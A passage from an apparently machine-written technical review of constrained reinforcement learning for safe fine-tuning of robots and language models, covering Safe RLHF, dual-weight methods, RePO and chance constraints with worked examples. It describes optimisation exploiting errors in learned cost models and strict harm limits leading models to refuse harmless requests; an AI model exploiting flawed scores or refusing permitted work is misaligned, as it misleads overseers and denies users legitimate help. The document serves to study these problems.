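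Unequal tuning adds to the problem. Milosevic and colleagues chose C-TRPO's barrier function partly for its performance in their own experiments, while most of the competing algorithms in the C3PO comparison used settings published with the benchmark. C-TRPO's final cost on PointGoal was above the limit in the C-TRPO paper, at 29.6, but below it in the C3PO paper, at 23.3. The C3PO paper describes C-TRPO with a different barrier function, which may explain the change, though it may also be due to chance.

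Results from five seeds are very uncertain. For example, CUP's final cost on CarButton was 71.5, with a confidence interval from about 43 to 129. Even with ten seeds, Spoor and colleagues warn that a method that is safe on average may still produce individual runs that violate the limit. They ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

Each task in the C3PO experiments has only one constraint, which Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' monitoring agent, described earlier, met four requirements at once, but on a much simpler task.

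Constraint violations are also harmless in a simulator, so an algorithm can exceed the limit thousands of times before it becomes safe. On a physical robot, high cost regret could mean damage or injury. Zou and colleagues tested a physical wheeled robot and reproduced a failure seen in simulation, but their trial compared two kinds of policy and did not measure safety during training.

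## Experiments on language models

A language model writes text by choosing one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model, for example to make its answers more helpful. Developers can pose this as a constrained problem, maximising helpfulness under a limit on expected harm. If the whole answer counts as one action, every episode has a single step, and the feasible set has a simpler shape than in robot control.

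### A whole answer as one action

The state is a prompt x, which arrives with probability D(x), and the action is an answer y. The policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives this answer. With a harm score c(x, y), the expected harm is

V_c(π) = Σ D(x) · π(y | x) · c(x, y).

The model does not influence which prompts it receives, so the prompt distribution D(x) is fixed and the expected harm is linear in the policy. The occupancy measure is the policy multiplied by D(x), so the feasible set is convex whether it is described by policies or by occupancy measures. Averaging the answer probabilities of two feasible policies therefore gives another feasible policy, which was not true in the two-decision example.

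Fine-tuning usually also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, typically the model before fine-tuning. The penalty discourages answers that exploit errors in the reward. The task is then to maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ ξ, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

For one prompt, leaving out the constant λξ, the Lagrangian is

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − λc(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

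Now define the policy

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms shows that r − λc equals β ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the Lagrangian leaves β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_λ is the only maximiser.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A has reward 1 and harm 0, answer B has reward 2 and harm 1, the reference model gives each half the time, and β = 1. The formula gives B a probability of 1/(1 + exp(λ − 1)). Without a constraint, λ = 0 and B has probability 0.73. Limiting this probability to 0.25 requires exp(λ − 1) = 3, so λ = 1 + ln 3, or about 2.10. The expected reward falls from 1.73 to 1.25.

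In the two-decision example, the right multiplier did not determine the policy. Here each λ determines exactly one policy, although the policy becomes very sensitive to λ when β is small. With β = 0.1, the probability of B drops from 0.73 to 0.27 as λ increases from 0.9 to 1.1.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined this with constrained reinforcement learning. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to give harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones.

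Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the mean cost instead and added an adjustable constant to make the limit stricter. They then trained with PPO and a learned multiplier.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that made it misbehave. On the evaluation prompts, human labellers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. In pairwise comparisons by people, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added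 new prompts and labels.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more favoured one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the learned multiplier. In the convex problem above, however, fixing the weight at its optimal value gives exactly the constrained optimum. The best weight may have fallen between the ones they tried, or changing the multiplier during training may have helped.

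### Computing the weight before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find the weight first and then train only once. By the derivation above, the dual function is

D(λ) = λξ + β · (the average of ln Z over prompts).

Z is an average over the reference model's answers, so one set of sampled answers is enough to estimate D for every λ, without any training. In the two-answer example, D(λ) = 0.25λ + ln((e + e^(2 − λ))/2), which has a minimum of 1.12 at λ = 2.10. This minimum equals the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, that a policy can achieve under the constraint.

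Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Their constraint required the mean safety score to rise by a given amount over the reference model's. They tried eight targets between −1.4 and 5.4, computed the safety weight λ for each, and trained models on pairs of better and worse answers according to the combined score. The trained models improved by about as much as the dual function predicted and nearly met the targets. Higher values of λ made the models safer but less helpful.

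About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate of λ at reasonably large targets. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the estimate was too high, particularly for strict targets, presumably because those targets rely on answers that are rare in the sample. Huang and colleagues also tested a version without separate reward and cost models, which did slightly worse. It infers the scores from the probabilities of two language models, one trained only for helpfulness and one only for safety.

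The agreement between prediction and result shows that the optimisation works, but it is weak evidence that the safety scores are accurate, because the same cost model supplied both the training signal and the scores. However, a separate comparison by GPT-4 Turbo showed the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) trains language models with the optimistic updates described in the section on convergence, which keep changing the multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses the multiplier to make the trade-off while the model generates text.

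### What a mean limit allows

This example has ten equally common prompts. Each has a harmless answer A with reward 1 and a harmful answer B with harm 1. B has reward 2 on nine of the prompts and reward 6 on the tenth. As before, the reference model chooses each answer with probability 1/2, and β = 1.

| Limit | Probability of B, nine prompts | Probability of B, tenth prompt | Mean harm | Mean reward |
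|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 2.15 |
| Mean harm at most 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| Harm at most 0.1 on each prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.14 |

Both limits lead to the same total harm. Under the mean limit, two thirds of it falls on the tenth prompt, because harm earns the most reward there. The per-prompt limit prevents this but lowers the mean reward by 0.23. It also needs separate multipliers, 7.20 for the tenth prompt and 3.20 for the other nine, while the mean limit uses a single multiplier of 4.28.

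A limit on mean cost lets safe answers offset unsafe ones when safe answers have negative costs, as they do in Safe RLHF. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +9, the mean is zero and the limit is met. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They fine-tuned a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the mean limit did not make it any safer.

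RePO replaces each answer's cost c with max(c, 0) before averaging. In the first section, replacing f with max(f, 0) left the feasible set unchanged because the maximum applied to the policy's total. Applying it to each answer's cost shrinks the set, since the average of max(c, 0) is zero only if every answer the model might give is safe. In training, RePO improves only helpfulness on safe answers, and penalises cost on the rest with a weight that can only increase.

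Peng and colleagues avoid the usual multiplier because they expect strong duality to fail when Slater's condition fails. The two-answer example has only a milder problem, the same one described earlier for some almost-sure constraints. When the limit is zero, π_λ gives B positive probability at every finite λ, so no multiplier produces the one feasible policy, but the duality gap is still zero.

The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. The cost column gives the mean score from Safe RLHF's cost model, and the next column gives the share of answers that score zero or below.

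| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
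| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF's mean cost on Alpaca-7B was far below zero, yet more than 9 per cent of its answers were unsafe by the same score. RePO's stricter goal was for no answer to have a positive cost, but 4 to 9 per cent still did.

RePO was more helpful than Safe RLHF on both models despite its stricter limit. But every policy that satisfies RePO's constraint also satisfies the mean constraint, so the best policy under the mean constraint must score at least as well on the training objective. Safe RLHF's mean cost of −12.50 suggests that it overshot the limit and gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. A fair measurement of how the stricter limit affects helpfulness would compare the two constraints after each method has reached its optimum.

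### Ways to limit the bad answers

A limit on the mean score controls how often harm occurs if the score is never negative. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that, under a limit μ on the mean of such a score, a share α of examples can exceed a threshold τ whenever ατ < μ. By Markov's inequality, the share can't exceed μ/τ. A mean limit gives no such bound for scores that can be negative, such as Safe RLHF's. When the score is the probability of harm, as in the ten-prompt example, the mean is the expected share of harmful answers.

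*Safety as a Budget* (2026) uses probabilities of this kind for models that take both images and text. It sets separate limits on the mean probability of harmful help on harmful prompts and the mean probability of refusal on benign prompts, so harmless answers to benign prompts can't compensate for harmful answers to harmful ones.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs by requiring first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained model exceeds any given cost level no more often than a reference model does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit on expected harm. This protects against errors in estimating the mean, but a model whose mean harm is reliably low can still give some very harmful answers.

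The feasible set stays convex under most of these constraints. Like the mean cost, the frequency with which the cost exceeds a given level is linear in the policy, so a chance constraint adds one linear constraint and stochastic dominance adds many. A limit on each prompt also adds many linear constraints. The main argument for a mean limit is therefore that it makes training easier, which is the reason Dai and colleagues gave. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, *Every Sample Counts* (2026) places a constraint on each example instead.

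### Protecting a model against harmful training data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested a chance constraint on a related problem. Fine-tuning a safe model on new data can make it unsafe again, especially if the data contain harmful answers. They limited the share of 5,000 safe example answers that could become much less probable under the model. The loss, which is minus the logarithm of an answer's probability, could rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5 per cent of the examples.

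The share of examples whose loss rises past the threshold of 0.1 changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The experiments instead use the average of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), where Δ is the rise in loss. An unchanged example counts as 0, one at the threshold as 1 and one with Δ = 0.2 as 2, so the average is never below the true share. The starting model scores 0 and lies strictly inside the feasible set. Each update follows the ordinary gradient unless a linear approximation predicts that the constraint will exceed its limit. The method then makes the smallest correction that brings the prediction back within the limit. With the settings in the experiments, CPO makes the same kind of prediction, and errors from small batches can still carry the model over the boundary.

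They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, with three random seeds. A moderation model then judged the answers to 700 harmful prompts. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | Share of harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model before fine-tuning | 0.350 | 0.170 |
| Fine-tuning without protection | 0.637 | 0.633 |
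| SafeGrad | 0.495 | 0.542 |
| AsFT | 0.348 | 0.138 |
| Chance constraint | 0.360 | 0.267 |

The constraint kept harm near its starting level, but the model gained only 0.10 in accuracy instead of 0.46. With SafeGrad, which removes conflicts between the task gradient and a safety gradient, the model learned more mathematics but became more harmful. With AsFT, which penalises updates that leave a safe direction, the model was as safe as with the constraint but learned nothing. On SST-2, a simpler task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the constraint lowered accuracy only slightly, from 0.973 without protection to 0.957, and reduced the share of harmful answers from 0.546 to 0.340.

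None of the seven competing defences uses the same update rule with a limit on the mean, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the chance constraint from that of the optimiser. A constraint defined relative to a starting model also preserves that model's faults. Preliminary safety training raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of harmful answers from 0.553 to 0.786, and the constrained models stayed between 0.776 and 0.794.

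### Learned scores

All these constraints limit a learned score that stands in for harm. After three rounds, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on all their data, and it correctly classified about 86 per cent of test answers as safe or harmful. Their annotators agreed on safety only 66.53 per cent of the time. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the cost model used to train Alpaca-7B with RePO rated 96 per cent of the resulting model's answers safe, while GPT-4 rated 72 per cent safe. Part of this gap may come from the prompts, which were only partly the same in the two evaluations.

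Optimisation can make such errors worse. Suppose that in the two-answer example, the cost model scores a tenth of the reference model's harmful answers, labelled C, as harmless. The reference model then gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. Limiting the scored harm to 0.25 reduces B to 0.25, but C rises to 0.16, compared with 0.07 without any constraint, so the actual harm is 0.41. Limiting the scored harm to zero would raise C further, to 0.21.

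Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the learned scores cause proportionally small losses in reward and safety. They measure these errors on answers from the reference model and leave the constants out of the bound. With β = 0.1, one extra point of combined reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 22,000, so an error on a rare answer may matter far more after training than before.

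The scores also affect whether helpfulness and harmlessness seem to conflict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes them as positively correlated, since PPO trained on reward alone gave the more harmless answer in 60.7 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. However, in the same experiment Safe RLHF reached a reward of 4.05, compared with 2.78 for unconstrained PPO. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so the PPO model had not reached its optimum. Both qualities can improve from a poor start and still trade off near the best policies, as they did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

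### Shared weights and longer tasks

The convex problem assumes that the model can set its answer probabilities for each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the constrained problem can be non-convex when such a network represents the policy.

Sharing can even make the feasible set empty. If both limits from *Safety as a Budget* are set to 0.1, a model that recognises harmful prompts can meet them by refusing those prompts and answering the rest. A model that can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones refuses both with the same probability ρ. If every answer to a harmful prompt is harmful, this model needs 1 − ρ ≤ 0.1 to meet the limit on harm and ρ ≤ 0.1 to meet the limit on refusing harmless prompts, which is impossible. Real models fall between these two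 cases, so a strict limit on harm can also make them refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Safe RLHF covered only single answers, and Dai and colleagues name longer conversations as future work. An agent that browses the web or runs programs receives new information after each action. The closed form no longer applies to the whole interaction, because it would require making favourable replies from websites and users more likely, and the agent controls only its own actions. Expected harm again involves products of probabilities. If an agent opens a file with probability p and then deletes it with probability q, the probability of deletion is pq, so the feasible set has a curved boundary, as in the two-decision example.

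*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this longer problem as a constrained Markov decision process with no fixed end. Its algorithm perturbs the policy slightly, collects human comparisons of the results, and uses them to estimate which changes improve helpfulness or reduce harm. It also collects judgements of whether behaviour is acceptable in absolute terms, which give a cautious estimate of the distance to each limit. A barrier and a variable step size keep every update inside the feasible set. The limits therefore apply during training as well as afterwards, which Safe RLHF and RePO do not require.
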